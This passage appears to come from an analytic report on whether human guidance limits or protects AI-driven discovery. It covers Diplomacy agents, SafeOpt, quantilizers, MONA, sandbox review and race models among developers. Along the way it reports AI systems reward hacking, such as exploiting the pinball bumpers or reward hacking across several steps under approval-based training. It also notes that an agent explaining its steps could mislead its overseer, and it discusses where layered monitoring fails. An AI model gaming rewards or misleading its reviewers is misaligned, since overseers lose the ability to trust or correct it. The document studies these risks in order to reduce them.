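where *Q* is the move's expected score, as a share of 1. Suppose that people play an odd move a hundred times less often than a familiar one. For the program to play both equally often, the odd move must have an expected score higher by λ ln 100. If λ is 0.1, the gap is 0.46, which is enormous in a game where seven equal players average 0.14. If λ is 0.001, the gap is less than 0.005.

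The program played against six copies of the imitation model. With the penalty weight λ set to 0.1, it scored 1.4 times as much as pure imitation and predicted human moves about equally well. With λ set to 0.001, it scored about 5% more than planning with no penalty. Staying somewhat close to human play therefore helped the program win, though its opponents were themselves imitations of people. Every version had some human guidance, because even the search without a penalty considered only the moves that the imitation model rated most likely, up to a maximum of 30.

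DORA learned to play Diplomacy without human guidance. In the two-player version, where there is nobody to cooperate with, it averaged 78% against top human players. In the full game, it scored only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human data, where a player of equal strength would average 14.3%. Yet SearchBot did even worse against six copies of DORA, scoring 1.1%. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did badly when they played with each other. DORA had apparently learned to play well by its own conventions, which no other players shared.

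In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined piKL with self-play to train two agents called Diplodocus. They tested the agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the Diplodocus agents ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd, with 13%. The scores had standard errors of three or four points, so the tournament doesn't prove that the Diplodocus agents were better than the best people, but their lead over DORA is clear.

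Diplodocus benefited from human data without being strictly confined to human play. Its planning modeled the players, itself included, as varying in how closely they followed human habits. It used human play to predict what the others would do, but after the first turn it chose its own move with a λ of just 0.0001, which put little restraint on the choice. Starting from human play was not enough on its own. In a contest among programs, an agent that started that way but then trained freely scored 15%, against 28–29% for Diplodocus.

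Staying too close to human behavior can also ruin performance. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports that in the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents trained only to imitate people scored zero in 71% of three-player games with copies of themselves. After further training that let them improve while staying near human play, they scored zero in 0.27%.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found something similar in simulated driving. They rewarded cars for reaching a destination without crashing or leaving the road. Cars that learned only by driving among copies of themselves caused a collision in 2.1% of tests with recorded human traffic. Adding a penalty for departing from a driving model based on 30 minutes of human data cut this to 0.7%. The penalty also lengthened trips from 38 to 64 time steps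 and raised the share of cars leaving the road from 0.6% to 1.4%.

The quality of the human model mattered too. Cars with only 10 minutes of data caused fewer collisions than those with none, but their total collision rate rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. The recorded drivers could not react to the cars, so the results may not carry over to real roads.

In a materials search, these findings apply to new laboratory procedures, which have to make sense to the technicians who carry them out. They don't apply to the strength of an alloy, which doesn't depend on human conventions.

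### Where narrowing is cheap and where it is expensive

Human guidance helps most when tests are scarce and people can recognise most of the worthless options. A laboratory that can make only ten compounds a week would do better to have a chemist screen the candidates than to choose at random. If the same laboratory has a reliable simulator that scores a million compounds overnight, the chemist's screening adds little and could exclude half of the useful compounds.

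Quick tests help only if the score is trustworthy. Go has an exact score and games that are quick to simulate, which helped AlphaGo Zero learn without human examples. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a more recent search for programs that find recurring patterns in DNA. An elaborate version made a language model follow the scientific method, with hypotheses and a memory of earlier results. Asking the model for one program after another and selecting by measured performance worked just as well, and the version with the least procedure did best. The extra guidance added nothing once measurement could sort good programs from bad. However, that guidance covered how to work rather than which ideas to allow, and the model still drew on everything it had learned from human writing.

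Narrowing the search can reduce discovery even on a small budget if the human judges have poor intuition. If they keep useful options as often as useless ones, *g* equals *f* and screening doesn't help. If they reject the useful ones more often, screening makes the search worse. This is most likely where a field has little experience to go on or its experts share a mistaken rule of thumb.

A search that gains from guidance may still have missed discoveries. In the opening example, the five useful compounds the laboratory finds would reveal nothing about the 50 the chemist threw out. OMNI's higher task counts have the same limitation, because they measure what the agent learned, not what the tasks it seldom tried might have led to.

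A guided search can still look outside the region that people prefer. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla, 2025) describes a tool for exploring simulated systems that form patterns, such as spots and stripes from reacting chemicals. The user describes the patterns they want, for example by setting how much of the image should be dark. About half of the search then builds on earlier results that fit the description, and the rest builds on any earlier result. The tool keeps everything it finds, so the user can see what else the system produces and change the description without starting again. Searching this widely is easy when each trial is a quick, harmless simulation, but a laboratory would have to pay for the extra experiments and make sure they were safe.

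## Whether the tradeoff can be tuned

A laboratory can limit a search to what its chemist already approves of, let it try anything, or choose a setting in between. Ideally, an intermediate setting would allow most of the discoveries with little of the danger. Theorists have worked out what happens near both extremes, and two methods, SafeOpt and quantilizers, define exact settings between them.

### An agent that tries everything

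Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. In practice, some mistakes, such as burning down a laboratory, can't be undone. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and asked what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly.

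Their agent has to become optimal in every environment that a computer program could describe. Let *h*ₜ be everything that has happened up to time *t*, *V*\* the most reward that any agent could expect from then on, and *V*^π the reward that this agent can expect. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \rightarrow 0.$$

This requirement is weak in one respect, because it measures both quantities from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent in a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as possible from inside the trap.

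In another respect the requirement is demanding. Suppose the materials system has mixed two reagents five times and got nothing useful. Its observations don't rule out an environment in which the sixth attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. The system has to do well in that environment too, so it must eventually make a sixth attempt, and the same argument then applies to a seventh. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent will try every computable course of action infinitely often. They assume only that the true environment never offers permanent near-maximal reward, because an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring.

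Suppose that one of those courses of action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent. The chance of surviving *n* attempts is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.01% after 10,000. This leads to the theorem that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning roughly that no action could bring it about any more. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated".

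Incapacitation can be milder than it sounds. As Cohen, Catt and Hutter note, nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. The theorem covers any event, including a laboratory fire, which people can make impossible by removing everything that burns. The theorem also gives no time scale, and a materials search that ends after 1,000 tests isn't meant to become optimal everywhere. The theorem shows that an agent that keeps exploring until it has tried everything will eventually cause any disaster that stays within its reach, but it doesn't show that wide searches end in disaster.

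An agent can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up on some options. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses at each step between a familiar action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and an untested one, which gives a reward of 1 from some unknown time onwards or never gives any. At the start, trying the untested action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stop. If the action would have started giving rewards at step 200, the agent misses that discovery, even though it was right to stop given what it knew.

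### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Near the opposite extreme, Cohen, Catt and Hutter built an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it tends to let a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the next action. Otherwise it does whatever it currently believes will earn the most reward. Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. In the long run, its expected reward at least matches the mentor's.

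The agent can do better than this guarantee requires. In a simulated ten-by-ten grid, some cells held rewards and others held traps that took 30 points from the agent at every step, forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee watched where the mentor went and then returned to the rewards by itself. Over 20 simulations, it did better on average than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

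Still, Mentee learns about new states mostly by watching its mentor visit them. If no chemist ever tries a family of alloys, Mentee has no reason to investigate them unless it already expects them to be good. Cohen, Catt and Hutter claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, provided the mentor's is. The agent might still extrapolate badly and enter a trap while pursuing a reward.

They also compare a mentor who acts with an overseer who can veto. If the overseer can recognise dangerous actions as they arise, a veto is better because it interferes with the agent less. But a mentor also protects against dangerous sequences of actions that people avoid only because they are complicated and unfamiliar. A veto doesn't, because the overseer would not recognise the danger.

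Cohen, Catt and Hutter knew of no guarantee that is stronger than matching a mentor but does not doom the agent. SafeOpt provides something like this, but only for a much narrower class of problems.

### Expanding a safe set

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes the settings of a machine without ever trying one that it has not shown to be safe. It works as follows:

1. Engineers name at least one setting that they know is safe.
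2. The algorithm tries a setting and measures both its performance and its safety margin.
3. From all the measurements so far, it estimates a range for the safety margin at every setting. The range is wide where there is little data.
4. It adds a setting to the safe set only if the low end of the range is good enough.
5. Within the safe set, it considers the settings that might be the best and those that might help enlarge the set. It tries whichever it is most uncertain about, and returns to step 3.

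To generalise from one setting to its neighbours, the original algorithm needs a limit *L* on how fast the safety margin can change. If *l*(*x*) is the low end of the estimated margin at a safe setting *x*, then another setting *x*′ counts as safe when

$$l(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0.$$

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends the method to several safety limits at once. It proves that, with a probability the engineers can choose, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting. After a finite number of trials, the algorithm also comes as close as the engineers specify to the best setting in the reachable safe region, which is the part of the safe region that a careful search can get to from its starting point. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding the best setting overall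 is generally impossible without trying something unsafe.

A gas that burns in air illustrates the problem. A mixture with too little gas won't ignite, and neither will one with too much, but anything in between can explode. Suppose that a dial from 0 to 10 sets the proportion of gas in a reactor, and that the true safety margin is

$$g(x) = |x - 5| - 1.$$

The margin is negative between 4 and 6, so those settings are unsafe. Settings from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 are safe. The best yield is 90%, at setting 9, while the best yield below the unsafe range is 40%, near setting 4.

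The engineers start at setting 2 and assume that the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit on the dial. The margin at 2 is 2, so everything out to 3 must be safe. The system tries 3, measures a margin of 1, and can go out to 3.5. The margin there is 0.5, which allows 3.75. Each trial covers half the remaining distance to 4, so the search never passes 4. If the system can measure the margin only to within 0.1, it stops at about 3.9. However long it runs, it ends up with a yield of about 40% and never identifies setting 9 as safe.

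Lowering *L* is a dangerous way to get across. If the engineers had assumed that the margin changes by at most 0.5 per unit, the first measurement would have appeared to prove that all settings out to 6 were safe, including the explosive ones.

Better ways to cross the unsafe gap require more knowledge. If somebody knows independently that setting 8 is safe, the engineers can add it to the starting set, and the search will expand from there as well. Adding a second dial may also provide a way around the gap. If the dial controls nitrogen, which stops the mixture from burning, the engineers could raise the nitrogen, increase the gas, and then remove the nitrogen.

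### The quadrotor experiments

The first test of SafeOpt on a real robot used a small four-rotor drone. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned two numbers that determine how strongly the drone corrects its position and speed. They started from a stable but slow controller and let the algorithm choose from 10,000 combinations, including some that were certain to cause a crash. In 30 test flights of five seconds each, the algorithm found a controller that moved the drone one metre quickly and smoothly, and no flight fell below the safety threshold. A standard optimisation method starts where it is most uncertain, so its first flight here would have used an unstable controller.

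In that experiment, "safe" meant that the drone performed about as well as it had at the start. The later paper shows how this definition can fail. With a different controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues measured performance only by how closely the drone kept to its target position. Abrupt movements scored well on this measure but amplified errors in the sensor readings. The algorithm kept widening its safe set to include more aggressive controllers until the drone had a serious crash, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

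They then added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, and the algorithm stopped widening the safe set before it reached the dangerous controllers. The theorem's guarantee therefore protects only against the harms that engineers have chosen to measure. For example, a materials system that monitors only temperature and pressure could expand its safe set without exceeding either limit and still produce a poisonous gas.

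The guarantee also depends on settings close to each other being similarly safe. That assumption is reasonable for two numbers in a drone's controller, but much less so for chemical compounds, since methanol is far more toxic than ethanol despite their similar structures. Berkenkamp and colleagues also describe their algorithm as mostly suited to problems with few dimensions. A materials laboratory could use it to tune a furnace, but would have trouble using it to decide which compounds to make.

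### Quantilizers

A quantilizer can cross a gap that stops SafeOpt, because it limits how likely the system is to choose an option, not how far away the option is. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the system ranks the options in a base distribution by how well it expects them to score. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks it comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring option every time.

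If the base distribution gives an option the probability *D*(*a*), a quantilizer chooses it with probability at most

$$\frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

The expected harm therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/*q*. Suppose that once in a million times the chemists would choose an experiment that causes a disaster, and once in 10,000 times they would choose one that leads to a great discovery. The table gives the highest probability of each.

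| *q* | Disaster, at most | Discovery, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

The same setting loosens both limits. The limit for the discovery is always a hundred times the limit for the disaster, because people were a hundred times more likely to choose the discovery. If people had been equally unlikely to choose either one, the two limits would be equal at every setting. MIRI similarly writes that agents of this kind reduce both the benefits and the risks of very capable systems.

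These are only upper limits. The actual probabilities depend on the score, which changing *q* does not improve. If the score ranks the discovery in the top 1% and the disaster below that, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will choose the discovery once in a hundred times and never choose the disaster. If the rankings are reversed, the laboratory gets the full increase in risk that *q* allows and no discovery.

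The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. With *q* = 0.01, a laboratory that makes 10,000 independent choices has up to a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1% if it had imitated its chemists. According to MIRI, Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Quantilizers also depend heavily on the base distribution. If a model of the chemists mistakenly gives the disaster a probability of 1 in 10,000, every limit in the disaster column becomes a hundred times higher.

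### Hidden benefits

The limit on each option's probability always holds. A stronger promise, about how well a quantilizer will perform overall, depends on an assumption that fits discovery poorly. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the true value of an option into the score *U* that the system sees and a hidden part *I* that it does not. If people's own choices lose at most *k* on average in the hidden part, and no option gains more than *c* there, then a quantilizer achieves an average true value of at least

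$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

Because of the last term, the guarantee weakens as the possible hidden benefits grow. Suppose that 1% of the chemists' experiments have a hidden benefit of 990 that the score doesn't measure, and the rest have a hidden harm of 10, so the average hidden result is 0. If the beneficial experiments also have the lowest scores, a quantilizer that drops the bottom 1% of options loses them all, and its average hidden result is −10. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

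This matters for open-ended search, where the most valuable results may not score well on any existing measure. *when to use quantilization* makes the same point by requiring that, on suitable tasks, the system not reduce the frequency of enormous benefits that nobody has noticed. It also requires that doing somewhat better than a human be good enough, and that people either write down or demonstrate everything important. A known manufacturing process fits these conditions better than a search for new science does.

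Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple simulations in which the visible reward differed from the true goal. In a pinball game, a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers did not want. Systems that maximised the visible reward exploited it in all three simulations, and quantilizers did better on the true goal. But only the strictest quantilizer in one simulation, where a one-legged robot had to hop forward, did substantially better than imitating people. In the other two simulations, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory's guarantee applied only to the pinball game, so it did not predict where the method would help.

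### Searching widely and acting narrowly

To do better than a single control on exploration, a laboratory needs a way to make valuable rare results more likely without making disasters more likely to the same degree. This is the problem of selective discovery.

One approach is to separate search from action. The materials system freely proposes experiments and tests them in a sandbox, a simulated or isolated environment where failures do no harm. The chemist looks at the results and decides which experiments to carry out for real.

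Suppose a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes 500 independent draws in the sandbox, and the disaster and the discovery both reach their limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The chances that each turns up at least once are

$$1 - 0.9999^{500} \approx 4.9\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

If the laboratory carried out all 500 proposals, those would be the chances of the real disaster and the real discovery. Suppose the chemist reviews the proposals after the sandbox tests. She rejects the disaster nine times out of ten and accepts the discovery just as often, because she can see that the discovery worked in simulation. If she makes the same decision each time a proposal reappears, the chance of a real disaster falls to about 0.5%, while that of the discovery stays at about 89%.

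The laboratory could also reduce the chance of disaster to 0.5% without any review, by raising *q* to 0.1 and carrying out all 500 draws. But the chance of making the discovery would then be only 39%. Raising *q* lowers both chances, while a competent review mainly lowers the chance of disaster.

When the chemist reviews an idea matters as much as how competent she is. If she had to approve ideas before seeing any results, she might accept the odd-looking discovery only one time in ten, and the laboratory's chance of making it would drop to about 10%. Testing ideas in the sandbox before she reviews them therefore answers much of the argument that human judgement limits discovery. AlphaGo searched in a similar way, playing out Move 37 in simulation before making the move on the board.

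The improvement depends on her noticing dangers that the sandbox misses. If the simulator doesn't model toxicity and she relies on it completely, she might approve a poisonous compound as readily as a useful one, and the chance of disaster would return to about 4.4%.

Searching longer does not always help, either. After 500 draws, the search has almost certainly found the discovery. After 50,000, it has almost certainly found the disaster too, and even if she rejects the disaster nine times out of ten, there is about a 10% chance that it happens. Beyond a certain point, searching longer for the same discovery does almost nothing except give her more chances to make a mistake, though it may still be worthwhile if other discoveries remain.

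The laboratory should also be careful about using the reviewer's decisions to train the system. MONA's loan experiment showed that approval based on simulated outcomes can bring multi-step reward hacking back. If the reviewer's decisions only determine what happens in the laboratory, they give the system no training signal. Even then, a system that submits only its highest-scoring proposals will tend to pick ones whose scores the simulator's errors have inflated.

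### Checkers, stages and budgets

Where a reliable automatic checker exists, it is the best way to tell good rare results from bad ones. Sheth and colleagues report that FunSearch, a DeepMind system that evolves computer programs with the help of a language model, needed about a million iterations to find a new method for packing items into bins. They cite this as an example of how much computation open-ended search can take. It also shows how wide a search can be when a bad program does no harm beyond packing bins inefficiently and software can test every result, since no panel could have reviewed a million proposals.

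Most laboratories have only partial checkers. Sheth and colleagues suggest arranging them in layers, so that cheap monitors screen everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable or expensive reviewers. If an automatic screen could clear 450 of the 500 sandbox proposals, the chemist could spend ten times as long on each of the other 50. This helps only if the screen rarely clears something dangerous, because no person will review the 450 proposals it clears.

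Staged widening limits how much harm a mistake can do. The laboratory might first make a milligram of a new compound, then a gram, then a kilogram, and check the results each time. Berkenkamp and colleagues similarly started by flying their drone in a circle at one metre per second, then used what they had learned to choose safe settings for slightly higher speeds, until they reached 1.8 metres per second. Cohen, Catt and Hutter make a similar point about parents, who try to arrange things so that a child might break an arm but not a neck.

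Expanding in stages works when a small trial can reveal a failure that would be large at full scale. It would have worked poorly for the cane toads, because a few toads in an enclosure could not have shown what a spreading population would do to the countryside. An organism that reproduces can also turn a small release into a large one without anyone approving the next stage.

Sheth and colleagues suggest a novelty budget, a cap on how much each output may differ from the last, to keep results understandable and to stop failures from compounding. The cap gives the chemist time to learn from one batch before judging the next, which addresses the worry that a novel search will go beyond what she understands. But many small steps can still lead somewhere dangerous, and a strict budget has the same weakness as SafeOpt, because it rules out jumps from one safe region to another. A laboratory could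 allow a few large jumps each month and review them far more carefully than its routine steps.

Caution can also be limited to the areas where it matters. MIRI mentions a version of Taylor's method that restricts a system's impact in one chosen domain and leaves it freer elsewhere. For the materials system, that might mean staying close to ordinary practice on pressure, temperature and toxic emissions while letting the composition of an alloy vary widely. People would need to know in advance which domains are dangerous, but would not need to judge which alloys are promising.

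### MONA's two dials

MONA, which rewards an agent for steps that an overseer approves of instead of for what happens later, can also be tuned. One of its settings is the horizon, which is how many steps ahead training credits an action for its results. Farquhar and colleagues mostly discuss a horizon of one step but also allow for a few. A longer horizon lets an agent learn useful plans that the overseer would not have thought to reward, but also reward hacks of the same length. Changing the horizon therefore affects both discovery and safety, much as changing *q* does.

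The other setting is how much work goes into the approval. In the simplest case, a programmer writes a fixed rule for scoring steps. Developers can also collect human ratings, train a model on them, or have an AI judge each step against written principles. The agent can explain why its step is a good idea, though this gives it more opportunity to mislead. For the most thorough approval, Farquhar and colleagues suggest tournaments, prediction markets and research projects devoted to deciding whether a step was wise. Slow methods like these are workable because approval happens during training, not while the agent is in use.

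More careful approval can separate useful unusual steps from harmful ones, which a longer horizon cannot do. Suppose the materials system proposes cooling a sample unusually slowly. A chemist with a minute to decide might give the step a low score. With two weeks, she could work out that slow cooling should produce larger crystals, and approve it for a reason she understands. She might also discover in that time that another odd step would corrupt the instrument's readings. Prediction markets remain a doubtful case, because traders may notice a hack that the overseer misses.

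Farquhar and colleagues describe a frontier between how much novel excellence an agent can achieve and how strong the evidence is that its actions do good. Changing the agent's optimization horizon moves it along that frontier. Better approval could move the frontier itself, though they did not test anything as complex as a research project.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues argue that no amount of tuning can remove the conflict. They describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, where speed is the rate at which a system produces new results. They write that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

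They give no proof of this, and their example is weak evidence for it. OpenClaw, a popular software agent, reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while its library of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. This is consistent with fast growth outpacing safety work, but there is no slower-growing library to compare it with. Many of the vulnerabilities could also be ordinary programming mistakes that have little to do with novelty.

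Improving speed, novelty or safety does not always mean giving up some of another. A program that searches for proofs can run ten times faster and try much stranger ideas while a proof checker continues to reject every invalid proof. A laboratory that replaces a slow, inaccurate toxicity test with a fast, accurate one might improve all three together. A laboratory that already gets the most it can from its tools does face a tradeoff, but that is true by definition and doesn't show that the tools cannot improve.

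A narrower version is convincing, and it concerns the time people have for review. If a system makes *n* proposals a week and each takes *t* hours to review properly, people can review them all only if

$$n \times t \le H,$$

where *H* is the hours they have available. With 40 hours a week, a chemist can review 240 routine proposals at ten minutes each, but only ten strange ones at four hours each. If the system makes 240 strange proposals, then 230 have to wait, which costs speed, or go ahead without a proper review, which costs safety. The laboratory could also ask for more routine proposals, which costs novelty. Reliable checkers relax this limit because they reduce the hours each proposal needs.

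Sheth and colleagues' practical advice holds despite the objection. They want developers to decide openly how much of each quality an application needs, because a research team that never decides will probably favour speed and novelty by default.

### Measuring selectivity

Laboratories could test whether any of these methods separates discoveries from disasters. They could hide known hazards and known discoveries among a system's proposals and count how many of each the reviewers approve. The approval rate for discoveries divided by the rate for hazards measures selectivity. The chemist in the sandbox example approves 90% of discoveries and 10% of disasters, so her selectivity is 9. Changing *q* doesn't affect selectivity, because it multiplies both limits by the same number.

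Such a test needs many hazards. If reviewers rejected all of 300 hidden hazards, the laboratory could be fairly confident that they approve fewer than about 1% of hazards like those. That may be good enough when the worst outcome is ruined equipment, but not when an accident could kill people. The test would also use hazards that somebody already understands, while an open-ended search might produce a kind that nobody has seen. The test can therefore show that a review process is poor more reliably than it can show that one is good.

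### When a sandbox does not help

A sandbox can keep fires, poisons and faulty programs from causing harm outside it, but it may not stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. If a search finds a way to make a dangerous pathogen easier to spread, the harm can begin when somebody reads the result. Testing the method in simulation increases the risk, because a confirmed method is more useful to an attacker than a speculative one. The chemist's review also comes too late, because by then she knows the method and the laboratory has a record of it.

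The laboratory could restrict who sees the results, or have software delete dangerous ones before anyone reads them. Both measures require the system to detect dangerous results, but a novel danger may not resemble the ones its designers listed, and a leak cannot be undone. Even a reliable checker may not help, because it can confirm that an algorithm for breaking widely used encryption is correct but cannot determine whether publishing it is wise.

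For subjects like these, people have to decide what to allow before the search begins, so keeping the search within an approved region makes sense even if that excludes some valuable results. The restriction can be narrow. Forbidding a search for ways to make pathogens more contagious would mean losing some medical knowledge, but the materials system could still try any alloy that the chemist considers unpromising.

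## Whether caution pushes competitors toward unsteered search

A laboratory can forbid its own materials system to try certain experiments, but it can't forbid a rival to try them. One objection to keeping a search within approved regions is that competition defeats the purpose:

1. Narrowing a search makes a developer slower or its products weaker.
2. Rivals gain from the gap.
3. They respond by steering their own searches less, and the cautious developer then has to loosen its restrictions to keep up.
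4. So caution by one developer raises the total risk.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, modelled *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety, and the team with the highest

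$$c - s$$

wins the race. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

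Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all teams choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

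$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If µ is at least *en*, they take full precautions. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the probability of a disaster in four cases.

| Teams | *e* | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
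| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the race model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take chances. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how much its own AI agents contribute to its research. The company thinks such disclosure should eventually be mandatory, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). In the model, this kind of news can raise the risk. But the model leaves out regulators and the public, who may need the figures to do anything about the race.

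Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety slows a team down, since their model subtracts each unit of safety, *s*, from a team's score. The model therefore shows what would follow if narrowing the search slowed a developer down, but it can't be evidence that this happens.

### How a rival responds to caution

Armstrong and colleagues calculated where teams end up when they all respond to one another. They did not work out what happens if one team commits to total safety, but the answer that follows from their assumptions goes against the competition argument.

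Take the two enemies in the top row of the table, neither of whom knows anyone's capability. Both choose a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose that one publicly commits to a level of 1. The other team's expected payoff becomes

$$s\left(1 - \frac{s^2}{2}\right),$$

where the bracket is its chance of winning. The best choice is about 0.82, so the rival becomes more careful. It will probably win anyway, and a disaster would cost it a prize that it now expects to get. The total risk falls from 50% to about 12%. Even the cautious team does better than before, with an expected payoff of 0.33 instead of 0.25.

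The cautious team has an incentive to break its promise. Once the rival has settled on 0.82, the cautious team would do better by quietly dropping its own safety to about 0.70. The rival would then cut its safety in response, and the two would slide back to 0.5. In this model, a team becomes more reckless when its rival does, and more cautious only when it believes the rival's caution will last.

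The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, said roughly that OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause covers safeguards on dangerous capabilities in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how developers would treat restrictions on a search.

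### Two developers and their payoffs

A race with a single winner poorly describes two materials companies that sell to the same customers for years. Suppose they share a market worth 10, so each gets 5 if both keep their searches narrow. Each wide search costs the company that runs it 1 in accidents and costs both companies a further 1 each, perhaps because customers lose trust in the whole industry. The table gives one company's payoff in three markets, which differ in how much business moves between the companies when only one searches widely.

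| Effect of a difference in width | Both narrow | Only we are wide | Only we are narrow | Both wide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wide company gains 3, the narrow one loses 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Both go wide |
| The wide company gains 1, the narrow one loses 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Each copies the other |
| The wide company gains 1, the narrow one loses 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Both stay narrow |

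In the top row, each company does better by going wide whatever the other does, so both drop their restrictions and end up with 2 instead of 5. In the bottom row, a company never gains by going wide. The middle row could arise if most of the customers who leave a narrow company go to a third supplier. Each company then wants to stay narrow as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and a credible promise may be enough to keep both narrow.

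With these costs, a company facing a narrow rival abandons its restrictions only if it would gain more than 2, and one facing a wide rival does so only if it would otherwise lose more than 2. The competition argument holds in only some markets, and nobody has measured these costs, gains and losses for AI developers. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses a similar choice, whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same decision. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one in turn. Conitzer argues that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes, which makes it hard to fill in a payoff table.

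### Companies founded to search without human guidance

If caution at established developers is pushing others toward unsteered search, new companies are a likely place to see it. Two recently founded companies are pursuing this kind of search.

Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of AlphaGo researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Fortune, 2026). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin describe a planned system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." The system would learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". People would still have some influence over what it finds because they would design that world, and a simulated world could also confine the system's mistakes.

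Recursive Superintelligence wants to automate AI research. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company said in its launch statement that the "fastest path to superintelligence" is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. In July, Amazon (2026) announced a $410 million agreement to supply Recursive with computing power. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, said in the announcement that its system could already outperform years of human optimisation, and that this advantage would compound as its research loops ran autonomously.

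Socher's statement is a sales pitch based on the first premise of the competition argument, that the developer that takes people out of the loop gets ahead. Investors evidently find it plausible, but it is a company's description of its own product. Epoch AI's test also gives some reason for doubt, because two leading models fell far short of a training method that people had invented.

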